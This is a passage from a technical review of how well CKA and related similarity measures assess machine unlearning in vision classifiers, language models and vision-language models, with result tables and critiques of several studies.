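| DUCK | 0.90 | 0.54 | 72.3% | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.70 | 0.40 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 50.4% |
| SCRUB | 0.53 | 0.70 | 65.7% | 76.4% | 46.5% |
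| EC | 0.39 | 0.05 | 73.8% | 76.8% | 45.0% |
| SalUn | 0.09 | 0.42 | 35.9% | 46.4% | 10.0% |
| Random labeling | 0.03 | 0.51 | 9.0% | 41.7% | 7.0% |

DELETE trains the model to reproduce its original answers with the forgotten classes masked out. The table omits pseudo-labeling, SCAR and COLA, which all had a CKA of at least 0.89. COLA first collapses features and then realigns them.

EC changed the features of the forgotten classes far more than retraining did, but its encoder stayed useful, scoring about 3.5 points lower than the original model on Office-Home and two points higher on CUB. SCRUB and contrastive unlearning, which had the next-lowest CKA among the methods that did not collapse, also beat the original on CUB.

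The table omits DomainNet because the original model's score of 72.7% looks wrong. All eight methods that did not collapse scored at least 80.9%. DELETE scored 83.5% even though its CKA with the original was 0.97, so the original's score may come from a different setup.

#### The same calculation on more data

These results allow further checks of CKA as a guide to downstream accuracy, this time with the original model as the reference. The first row of the table below repeats the correlations calculated from Kim and colleagues. The others apply the same formula to three experiments by Lee and colleagues, including one in which the forgotten classes resemble the birds in CUB and one with Swin-Tiny. All rows exclude methods that severely damaged the model.

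| Experiment | CKA reference | Methods | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine-method study | Retrained | 6 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50, random classes | Original | 8 | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, bird-like classes | Original | 8 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Swin-Tiny, random classes | Original | 7 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Most of the correlations are positive, so CKA probably gives some information about downstream accuracy. But none of those measured against the original model is large enough to rule out chance, and the correlation on CUB changes sign between networks. An auditor could not know in advance which row a new model would follow.

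The same named method can also produce different models. Accuracy on the birds after contrastive unlearning was 33.9% in the study by Kim and colleagues, but 50.4% and 46.7% in the two ResNet-50 experiments by Lee and colleagues, who searched for good settings for each method. The correlations therefore describe particular tuned models rather than the methods in general.

Comparing versions of one method avoids that problem. When Lee and colleagues changed the weights of EC's first three stages from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, CKA rose only from 0.39 to 0.40, but accuracy on Office-Home fell from 76.8% to 64.7% and accuracy on CUB rose from 45.0% to 48.7%. In another test, they kept the stage weights fixed and changed the balance between the two losses. Two versions with CKA scores of 0.53 and 0.54 had accuracies of 61.5% and 70.8% on Office-Home.

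Features sometimes remained useful even when CKA was very low. SalUn reduced Swin-Tiny's CKA to 0.16 and its accuracy on the retained classes to 6.8%, but the model's features still classified 55.2% of the birds correctly. With DUCK, CKA was 0.75 and the figure was 53.0%.

#### Low CKA without forgetting

A low CKA score on the forgotten classes is not reliable evidence of forgetting either. Lee and colleagues also tested ten methods for removing ten classes from CIFAR-100. Random labeling had the lowest CKA with the original model, 0.45, followed by SalUn at 0.59. These two had forgotten the least by IDI, with scores of 0.93 and 0.87. Their models still correctly classified 19% and 24% of test images from the forgotten classes, while no other method's model exceeded 5%.

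On ImageNet, SCRUB and DELETE had nearly the same IDI, 0.70 and 0.73, although their CKA scores were 0.53 and 0.97. SCRUB had rearranged the features of the forgotten images without removing much more information about their labels than DELETE did.

EC's low CKA on ImageNet probably reflects real forgetting, since its IDI is close to zero. But a version of EC without the extra networks had a higher CKA, 0.63, and an IDI of −0.23. A negative IDI means that the features hold less information about the forgotten labels than the retrained model's do, so this version had forgotten too much even though its features were closer to the original model's.

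### Forgetting classes that resemble the downstream task

When the forgotten classes are random, a retrained encoder may do about as well on other tasks as the original, so high downstream accuracy is weak evidence about whether an unlearned model has forgotten anything. Kim and colleagues propose a harder test, in which the auditor removes the ImageNet classes most similar to those in a downstream dataset. Retraining without these classes should make the encoder's features less useful for that dataset. If an unlearned model still performs like the original there, it has probably retained information about the removed classes.

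Lee and colleagues ran this test with the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to CUB.

| Model | CKA with the original | Office-Home | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 80.28% | 43.00% |
| Retrained | 0.787 | 80.50% | 22.82% |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.847 | 80.39% | 46.73% |
| EC | 0.779 | 79.58% | 45.46% |
| SCRUB | 0.645 | 72.48% | 23.54% |

The retrained model's CKA with the original was well below 1. It performed as well as the original on Office-Home but lost almost half of its accuracy on CUB, so no conversion from CKA to downstream accuracy could have been right for both tasks.

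EC's CKA with the original model differs from the retrained model's by less than 0.01, but EC classified about twice as many birds correctly. EC is therefore the better model for a user who wants good bird features, but it doesn't reproduce the result of retraining. Its accuracy on CUB was 22.6 points above the retrained model's, and only contrastive unlearning had a larger gap. SCRUB came within a point of the retrained model on CUB, but it lost eight points on Office-Home, and its accuracy on the retained ImageNet classes was 63.8%, compared with 75.9% for the original.

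Lee and colleagues conclude that EC remains effective in this harder setting. Its IDI of 0.20 supports this conclusion, but its accuracy on CUB, the dataset used to choose which classes to forget, does not.

### A ranking that the retrained model would lose

Lee and colleagues rank the methods by a harmonic mean of nine scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Four cover accuracy on the forgotten and retained classes, three cover the gap in k-NN accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, and two are based on IDI and CKA. One very low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, and several good ones can't make up for it. The CKA score is $100\times(1-\mathrm{CKA})$, so any movement away from the original model raises it.

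The ranking leaves out the retrained model, but its place can be calculated from the paper's formula and data. With random ImageNet classes, it would score 57.3, because its CKA score is only 13.8. The last column of the table is also a calculation. A model gets full marks if its CKA with the original equals the retrained model's, and loses points for a difference in either direction.

| Model | Score by the published formula | Score if CKA should match the retrained model's |
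|---|---|---|
| EC | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 70.7 | 84.5 |
| SCRUB | 66.3 | 69.4 |
| SalUn | 59.6 | 49.0 |
| Retrained | 57.3 | 95.0 |
| DUCK | 44.7 | 81.5 |

Under the published formula, the gold standard scores below SalUn, whose accuracy on the retained classes was only 36%. With the other target for CKA, contrastive unlearning scores slightly above EC, and DUCK is close behind. EC is still a strong method, but most of its lead comes from treating a lower CKA as always better.

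### The Representation Unlearning Score

Le and colleagues try to solve this by treating the two sets of images differently. Their Representation Unlearning Score (RUS) is the harmonic mean of a forgetting term $\Phi$ and the CKA on the retain set, $\mathrm{CKA}_r$:

$$\mathrm{RUS}=\frac{2\,\Phi\,\mathrm{CKA}_r}{\Phi+\mathrm{CKA}_r}.$$

The score has two versions, depending on the reference model. If the reference is the retrained model, $\Phi$ is the CKA on the forget set, so the unlearned model should resemble the reference on both the retain and forget sets. If only the original model is available, $\Phi$ is 1 minus the CKA on the forget set, so the unlearned model should resemble the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set.

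For example, the CKA between their method POUR-D and the original model was 0.23 on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 0.95 on the other classes. The forgetting term is therefore $1-0.23=0.77$, and RUS is $2\times0.77\times0.95/(0.77+0.95)$, or 0.85. Against the retrained model, the two CKA scores were 0.31 and 0.94, and their harmonic mean is 0.47.

| Model | RUS with the original as reference | RUS with the retrained model as reference |
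|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0.84 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| FCS, which also uses the retain set | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| POUR-D | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| DELETE | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Random labeling | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.29 |

Le and colleagues find a similar trend whether CKA compares the unlearned model with the original model or with the retrained one. That is roughly true of the methods that use only the forget set, but FCS has the lowest score of any method in one comparison and the second highest in the other. Gradient ascent looks almost as good as fine-tuning when compared with the original model, but far worse when compared with the retrained one.

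The version of the score that uses the original model as the reference rates POUR-D slightly higher than the retrained model it is meant to imitate. The maximum score of 1 would require a CKA of zero on the forget set, but the retrained model's CKA there was 0.26. In additional tests with the same version, Le and colleagues report scores of 0.81 for both SalUn and SCRUB. POUR-D's score varied by 0.03 across three runs, so its lead over these two methods is not large.

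CKA measured against a retrained model uses the right reference, but its scores need a baseline. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, still scores 0.42 on CIFAR-10, the same as Boundary Shrink and higher than DELETE, random labeling or gradient ascent. On CIFAR-100 the original scores 0.68 and no unlearning method scores higher, so POUR-D's 0.65 could be mistaken for progress if it were reported alone.

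A worse problem appears with PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue. Le and colleagues took an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new classification head on the tissue images, so the encoder was never trained on the class to forget. Retraining the head without that class leaves the encoder unchanged, so its CKA with the original is 1 on every set and its RUS is zero.

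POUR-D got the highest RUS in this experiment, 0.63, by changing an encoder that contained nothing that needed to be unlearned. Its accuracy on the retained tissue types fell from 87.5% before unlearning to 81.1%. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised that accuracy to 97.8% and reduced accuracy on the forgotten tissue to zero, but its RUS was only 0.05. Fine-tuning was also more accurate on the retained types in images from a different source, at 87.0% compared with 80.9% for POUR-D, despite its lower RUS.

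### Should CKA with the original be high or low?

These papers disagree because they use CKA for different purposes. Lee and colleagues want it low because they compute it only on forgotten classes and worry about information that survives in the features. Le and colleagues want it low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Kwon and colleagues also count low similarity to the original model as part of the ideal, though the more meaningful result for their method is that it came closest to the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues score methods by how closely a model matches the retrained one in accuracy and in how easily an attacker can tell which images it was trained on, rather than by CKA.

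Each reading makes sense for some combination of goal and data:

| Goal | Comparison inputs | Sensible reading of CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Match the retrained model | Forget set | It should be about as low as the retrained model's, and no lower |
| Match the retrained model | Retain set | It should be about as high as the retrained model's |
| Remove an ability, even if retraining would leave some of it | Inputs that call for the ability | A low score is acceptable, but only a test of the ability can confirm its removal |
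| Keep the encoder useful for another task | Inputs from that task | A high score suggests little change, but only accuracy on the task shows whether a change did harm |

The first two rows have no universal target value. On the forgotten classes, the retrained model's CKA with the original was 0.26 for one CIFAR-10 class, 0.73 for ten CIFAR-100 classes, and 0.86 for 100 random ImageNet classes in ResNet-50. It was 0.89 in Swin-Tiny, where both models started from the same pretrained weights. The number of forgotten classes probably explains part of the range. Images from a single class differ only in details that a classifier has little reason to represent consistently. Images from a hundred classes also show the large differences between kinds of objects, and retraining preserves many of those differences. A CKA of 0.5 on the forget set would therefore mean too little change in the CIFAR-10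 experiment and too much in the ImageNet one.

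## What CKA shows in unlearned language and vision-language models

Retraining a large language model is rarely affordable, so an auditor can often compare the unlearned model only with the original. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used CKA to make this comparison and study whether a language model can recover something it seems to have forgotten.

Most of the experiments used two open models. Yi-6B was trained to forget abstracts of scientific papers and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B was trained to forget mathematics problems. The experiments on Yi-6B compared six methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, random labeling, and versions of the first two that also train on retain data or penalize changed predictions on that data. Some experiments were repeated with five more models and four more methods.

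Some runs handled a single deletion request, while others handled up to 100 in a row, each starting from the model produced by the previous request. Unlearning was followed by relearning, a brief fine-tuning on about as much data as the deletion requests had covered. The relearning data came from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text.

### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify the outcomes by two questions. Did unlearning also damage performance on retained data, and does relearning bring back performance on the forget set? Let $E(\theta,T)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on a task $T$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights of the original, unlearned and relearned models. The two quantities that matter are

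$$\Delta_u(T)=E(\theta_0,T)-E(\theta_u,T),\qquad \Delta_r(T)=E(\theta_0,T)-E(\theta_r,T).$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ is close to zero on the forget set.

| Regime | What happens | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Mainly the forget set suffers, and relearning restores it | Single requests |
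| Reversible, catastrophic | Performance collapses everywhere, and relearning restores it | Many requests at a low learning rate |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Performance collapses everywhere and stays low | Many requests at a high learning rate |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Only the forget set suffers, permanently | Only when relearning could not use the forget set |

The last regime, irreversible forgetting without catastrophic damage, is the goal of unlearning, but there is little evidence for it. Xu and colleagues found it with a method that updates only the most influential weights. In one run, forget accuracy on Yi-6B fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But retain accuracy had also fallen by 14 points, a large drop for a result classed as "non-catastrophic". They call this case only "seemingly irreversible" because, in their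 main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost performance.

The definitions set no numerical thresholds, and whether forgetting counts as reversible depends on the type and amount of data used for relearning. After 100 requests of gradient ascent at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$, Yi-6B's forget accuracy was zero. Relearning with a tenth of the forget set raised it to 67.3%. The same amount of retain data or unrelated text left it near zero, but ten times as much raised it to 75.9% with retain data and 65.7% with unrelated text. An auditor who tried only a small amount of unrelated text would have concluded that the forgetting was irreversible.

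### Gradient ascent at three learning rates

Xu and colleagues examined each layer with four measures. Besides CKA, they computed the cosine between the two models' top principal components (PCA similarity) and the movement of the average features along the original model's top two components (PCA shift). They also computed the Fisher information of the weights, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct output with respect to each weight. It is large for weights that strongly affect the predictions.

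After a single unlearning request, all four measures barely changed on Yi-6B, and CKA was nearly 1 in every layer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the features were intact and the forgetting superficial. But the unlearning method used for these measurements, gradient ascent, had lowered retain accuracy by at least 11 points, from 65.5% to between 49.5% and 54.0% depending on the learning rate. They report a loss of only 2–5% on the retain set, which fits the gentler methods but not gradient ascent.

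With 100 requests, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made a large difference. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, with relearning on the forget set. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 20%. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems. Xu and colleagues plot CKA as curves without tabulating the values, so the last column follows their description of the curves.

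| Learning rate | Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original | 78.9% | 65.5% | 73.1% | 39.6% | 1 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | Unlearned | 16.8% | 14.4% | 69.5% | 12.3% | High |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | Relearned | 80.8% | 65.2% | 73.4% | 39.9% | High |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | Unlearned | 9.1% | 6.2% | 19.6% | 0.0% | High |
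| $5\times10^{-6}$ | Relearned | 80.0% | 65.0% | 70.2% | 39.9% | High |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | Unlearned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% | Close to 0 in most layers |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | Relearned | 2.1% | 1.8% | 19.7% | 0.0% | Close to 0 in most layers |

Before relearning, the models at the two higher rates both guess on CommonsenseQA and solve no mathematics problems. Their CKA curves are very different, though, and after relearning one model recovers nearly all of its performance while the other recovers almost none. At the two lower rates, CKA is high for both models, even though one still scores 69.5% on CommonsenseQA before relearning and the other is guessing. In these runs, high CKA was associated with recoverable performance, regardless of how well the model performed before relearning.

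The mathematics scores are the best evidence that the abilities survived inside the model, because fine-tuning on abstracts and code is very unlikely to have taught it grade-school mathematics from nothing and returned its score almost exactly to the original. The recovery of forget accuracy is harder to interpret. Accuracy on this kind of text usually means the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, much of which depends on general skill with language and code. A model that had never seen the forget set might also score well, and Xu and colleagues give no retrained baseline to show how well.

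#### Why accuracy can collapse while CKA stays high

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by treating unlearning as a small change to each layer. With two linear layers $W_1$ and $W_2$, and changes $E_1$ and $E_2$, the new model computes

$$(W_2+E_2)(W_1+E_1)=W_2W_1+E_2W_1+W_2E_1+E_2E_1.$$

If each change is 1% of the size of its layer, the last term is about 0.01% of the size of the first and hardly matters, but if each change is 50%, the last term is about 25%. Small updates near the output can make the wrong token score higher than the right one without changing earlier layers, while the effects of large updates in many layers compound.

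This explains why larger updates distort the features more, but it doesn't show that relearning cannot undo the distortion. It also makes the high CKA after a single request less surprising. When the features change only slightly, CKA falls with the square of the change, so it would stay near 1 after almost any light fine-tuning, whether or not accuracy dropped.

### How far the evidence goes

For repeated unlearning requests, the main CKA curves for gradient ascent on Yi-6B cover only five settings: three learning rates with 100 requests, and two smaller numbers of requests at the highest rate. Across these settings, larger updates both lower CKA and make recovery harder, so one could have predicted the outcome from the learning rate and number of requests without computing CKA.

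The contrast in accuracy holds more widely. In Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, gradient ascent at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$ reduced accuracy to below 3% on both sets, and relearning restored it almost fully. After gradient ascent at $5\times10^{-5}$, relearning restored less than 5%.

In one result from Qwen-2.5-7B, higher CKA did not go with better recovery after relearning. Xu and colleagues report that on the mathematics task, negative preference optimization kept CKA much higher than gradient ascent did at high learning rates. Yet with six requests at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, neither model recovered. Negative preference optimization reduced GSM8K accuracy from 80.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy was zero after relearning. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to zero, and relearning raised it to 1.1%.

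Relearning can also damage a model. After six requests at $3\times10^{-5}$, the version of gradient ascent that also trains on retain data left Yi-6B almost unharmed, with 77.0% forget accuracy and 37.8% on GSM8K. Relearning on the forget set then lowered these scores to 61.6% and 7.3%. Xu and colleagues list each relearning run under the same learning rate as the unlearning, so the large steps may have caused the drop. Relearning damage probably isn't the main reason that gradient ascent failed to recover after 100 requests, because models unlearned with negative preference optimization went through the same relearning and still had a retain accuracy of 45.6%. But whether a model's damage appears "irreversible" depends partly on the relearning procedure.

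Some of the reported results are also unreliable. For random labeling after six requests at $3\times10^{-5}$, forget accuracy is 72.7% in the main table but 0.4% in the appendix, although the rows for plain gradient ascent match between the two.

Xu and colleagues use ordinary CKA, which can be too high when a layer has thousands of features and there are too few inputs. This bias could raise the high curves further, but it can't produce curves close to zero, so the collapse at the highest learning rate is the more secure finding. The collapse also isn't confined to forget-set inputs, since the curves for retain-set inputs lead to similar conclusions.

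### Their summary number is not CKA

Xu and colleagues summarize drift with the mean PCA distance. Write $m_i$ for the change in the average features at layer $i$, and $c_{i,1}$ and $c_{i,2}$ for the original model's top two principal components there. Over $L$ layers, the distance is

$$D=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{(m_i\cdot c_{i,1})^2+(m_i\cdot c_{i,2})^2}.$$

$D$ measures the shift in the average features, which CKA removes by centering. If unlearning adds the same vector to the features of every input, $D$ can be very large while CKA stays at exactly 1. $D$ is zero, and CKA falls, when unlearning scrambles the features of individual inputs but leaves their average unchanged. $D$ also doubles when all the features double, so its values are not comparable across models.

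For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, $D$ on the forget set was 9.6, 11.5 and 133.2 at the three learning rates, and only the last model failed to recover. Xu and colleagues therefore present $D$ as a warning sign that an auditor can check before relearning. It works less well across methods, where a model with a smaller distance can be much harder to repair. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at $5\times10^{-6}$ gave a distance of 2.56, and relearning raised retain accuracy from zero to 60.5%. Negative preference optimization at $6\times10^{-5}$ gave a distance of 1.26, but relearning raised retain accuracy only from 21.6% to 24.8%.

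### Can CKA detect particular facts?

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested whether CKA can show if a language model still contains particular knowledge. Using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, they trained 30 Llama-3.2-1B models on data that included the forget set and 30 on data that did not. They then computed each model's CKA with a reference model trained only on the retain set.

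If CKA detected the knowledge, it should have given models without that knowledge higher similarity scores to the reference. Success is typically measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a metric correctly ranks a randomly chosen model from one group against one from the other. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. CKA scored 0.648, Fisher information scored 0.712, and Truth Ratio, which uses only the model's outputs, scored 0.947.

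This does not contradict Xu and colleagues' results. Their gradient ascent runs ruined working models, a change large enough to reorganize whole layers. A few hundred facts about fictional authors are a very small part of what a language model represents, so knowing them hardly affects a layer's geometry. CKA may therefore distinguish a ruined model from a working one but fail to detect whether a model still knows a particular fact.

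Lee, Kim and Jo also tested each measure's stability, drawing on 150 models unlearned with eight methods. For each measure, they used only the models that kept at least 80% of the original's general performance and that the measure classified as unlearned. When they compressed the models' weights to 4 bits, CKA scored 0.997 out of 1 for stability. The score is high partly because CKA is insensitive to changes in general, including those caused by compression.

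After one epoch of relearning, CKA scored only 0.013. Let $\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}$ be the change that relearning causes in the unlearned model's score and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}$ the change that it causes in the retrained model's. The stability score is

$$R=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}|+|\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}|}.$$

Lee, Kim and Jo attribute the low value to shifts in overall geometry that occur even under brief fine-tuning. However, the formula may exaggerate the problem, because $R$ is zero whenever the two changes have opposite signs, even if both are tiny. The retrained model is itself the reference, so its CKA starts at 1 and can only fall, while an unlearned model's CKA can rise or fall.

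#### Testing the features by using them

Their alternative, the Unlearning Depth Score, tests in two stages whether the original model can still use the unlearned model's features to produce the forgotten answer.

1. At one layer, replace the original model's features with the retrained model's, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. This fall, $\Delta^{S1}$, is the effect of never having learned the fact.
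2. Do the same with the unlearned model's features, which gives $\Delta^{S2}$.

The ratio $\Delta^{S2}/\Delta^{S1}$, limited to between 0 and 1, measures how much of the fact is gone at a given layer. In one example, $\Delta^{S1}$ was 0.838 and $\Delta^{S2}$ was 0.088 at layer 11, so the ratio was 0.105 and the answer was still almost fully recoverable at that layer. The final score averages the ratios over layers where $\Delta^{S1}$ exceeds 0.05, with more weight on layers where it is larger.

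This score separated the two groups of models with an area under the curve of 0.971. The researchers devised the score themselves and tested it only on TOFU. It also assumes that the original model can use the other models' features, which is plausible when all the models start from the same pretrained weights but not when the retrained model starts from random ones.

The same example shows how a change in representation can be mistaken for forgetting. Logit lens, a simpler tool, applies the model's output layer directly to a middle layer's features to see which word they predict. It scored the fact as 80% erased, while the Unlearning Depth Score put it at 21%. The features had changed so that the output layer could no longer decode them directly, but the original model's remaining layers could still recover the answer from them.

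### A shared shift that CKA would miss

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, decided against CKA for a similar reason. They wanted to measure how far each question's features moved, and CKA describes only the arrangement of a whole set. They translated TOFU into four more languages, made Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B forget 1% of the authors, and measured the cosine similarity between each question's features before and after unlearning.

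Sample size is another reason to avoid ordinary CKA here. One percent of TOFU is two authors with 20 questions each, or 40 inputs. With 40 inputs and the 3,584 features of a Qwen2.5-7B layer, the formula for unrelated random features gives an ordinary CKA of about 0.99. Real features are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller, but a high score would still be weak evidence that the representations are similar.

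The cosines stayed high through the early and middle layers and fell in the later ones, which prepare the output. Xiang and colleagues then used data on authors outside the forget set to estimate the average direction in which unlearning shifts the features. Reversing this shift while the model ran, with no further training, recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. These figures are upper limits because Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the correction on the forget set.

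The correction moves every question's features in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the length of the feature vector. If the lengths are similar, this is almost a constant shift, and CKA's centering removes constant shifts. CKA may therefore miss much of the change that made these models appear to forget.

### Models that handle images and text

CKA can show whether unlearning with text also changes how a vision-language model represents images, and vice versa. *One Modality to Forget Them All* tested this with LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and connect an image encoder to a language model in different ways. Each model learned to refuse harmful requests using text in one experiment and images in another. The researchers then checked whether it also refused harmful requests in the other modality.

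Debiased CKA between the original and unlearned models was computed on 100 samples from each of four input types: harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. It stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. It dropped most on harmful inputs of the type used for unlearning.

Across three models and two experiments, lower CKA on the other type of input went with stronger transfer of the refusals in five of six cases. This is weak evidence for a general link. If each case were a coin toss, at least five of the six would show this pattern about 11% of the time, and the cases aren't independent, since each model appears twice.

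In the sixth and more informative case, unlearning on text cut the share of harmful image requests that LLaVA failed to refuse from 86% to 1%, while CKA on images was still 0.95. The researchers suggest that LLaVA uses the same decision boundary for text and images near its output, so moving the boundary changes its behavior on both without changing the features much. They did not test this directly. The features may instead have changed along a minor component, which would barely affect CKA. A CKA of 0.95 also means that the Gram matrix changed by at least 31%, which is more than their phrase "almost no change" implies.

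Unlearning on images transferred less evenly. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse harmful text requests and its accuracy on VQA-v2, a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures.

| Model | Harmful text not refused, before | Harmful text not refused, after | VQA-v2, before | VQA-v2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6% | 40.3% | 75.9% | 75.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2% | 3.1% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
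| IDEFICS | 100.0% | 31.9% | 23.7% | 11.5% |

The refusal figures come from matching standard phrases, so gibberish counts as a failure to refuse. A safety classifier labeled only 13.9%, 2.8% and 9.7% of the answers after unlearning as harmful, though human raters found that it missed many harmful answers.

InstructBLIP had the earliest and deepest drops in CKA, starting around layer 20, but lost no accuracy on VQA-v2, which tests question answering about images. IDEFICS lost half of its accuracy with a smaller drop in CKA. The comparison is imperfect because CKA fell most on harmful inputs, while VQA-v2 uses ordinary ones. Even so, ranking the three models by their largest drop in CKA would not have identified the one that lost accuracy.

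A large drop in CKA did not make the refusals durable. After unlearning from text, InstructBLIP failed to refuse 57.7% of harmful requests presented in new visual forms, IDEFICS 64.4% and LLaVA 69.2%. CKA showed almost no change in LLaVA's image features and the largest change in InstructBLIP's, yet both models returned to their old behavior in most cases.

Neither this study nor the one by Xu and colleagues reports scores on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across 57 subjects. Their results on other benchmarks rule out a simple conversion from CKA to general ability, since Yi-6B had a high CKA both when it scored 69.5% on CommonsenseQA and when it scored at chance. A stronger test would compute debiased CKA on general text for many unlearned models with similar forget accuracy, and check whether CKA predicts their MMLU scores better than the learning rate does.

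## When CKA stays high but the features have lost something

CKA can stay high even when the features are damaged because it gives little weight to low-variance directions, because similar inputs raise the score regardless of what the networks compute, and because it does not account for the layers that use the features. Most of the evidence comes from models that never went through unlearning. The exception, a 2026 study of unlearned language models, does not compute CKA.

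### Low-variance directions that a task depends on

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judge similarity measures as statisticians judge tests, by their sensitivity and specificity. A good measure responds to changes that affect what a model can do and ignores changes that do not. They compare CKA with projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) and orthogonal Procrustes. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the representation. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.

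The specificity test used BERT, an older language model with 12 layers of 768 features, and compared five pairs of networks trained from different random seeds. PWCCA measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two networks than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the layer. CKA did better and could distinguish the other network's seventh layer from its fourth and tenth. Procrustes could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

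In their sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. They called the deletion detectable by a given measure once it changed the features more, on that measure, than a change of random seed did. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

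| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA showed the change, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

An auditor of unlearning who counts a drop in CKA only if it exceeds the variation between retrained models is applying the same rule. In this experiment, an auditor using that rule would have missed a loss of nearly 17 points. But the experiment deleted components in order of size, which unlearning does not do, so the 97% is not an estimate of what a real audit would miss.

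#### Why Procrustes notices more

If both sets of features are centered and scaled so that their squared entries add up to 1, the squared Procrustes distance is

$$\min_Q\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=2-2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*,$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, and squaring makes the small ones count for even less.

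An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a layer has 768 components, and that the variance of the $i$-th is $1/i$ of the first one's. Deleting all but the top 23 removes 48% of the total variance. CKA with the original is still

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le23}1/i^2}{\sum_{i\le768}1/i^2}}\approx0.987,$$

while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 2. The four photographs, which lost the difference between day and night at a CKA of 0.994, were a small case of the same thing.

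#### The benchmark

Ding and colleagues built a larger benchmark because a single deletion experiment could be unrepresentative. They used the most accurate model or layer in each collection as the reference, and measured how much each of the others differed from it in accuracy and in features. They then computed the rank correlation between these two differences. The table gives Spearman's correlation. PWCCA could not be used on the image networks because they had more features than inputs.

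| What varied | Accuracy compared | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | HANS, which catches models that rely on word overlap | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
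| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.507 | 0.485 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe on house numbers | 0.372 | 0.363 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.041 | 0.060 | – |

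CKA is a reasonable measure overall. It had the highest correlation wherever the layer varied, and its average was close to Procrustes's for language (0.557 against 0.580) and images (0.307 against 0.303). It fell behind when the models differed in deleted components or in the fine-tuning seed.

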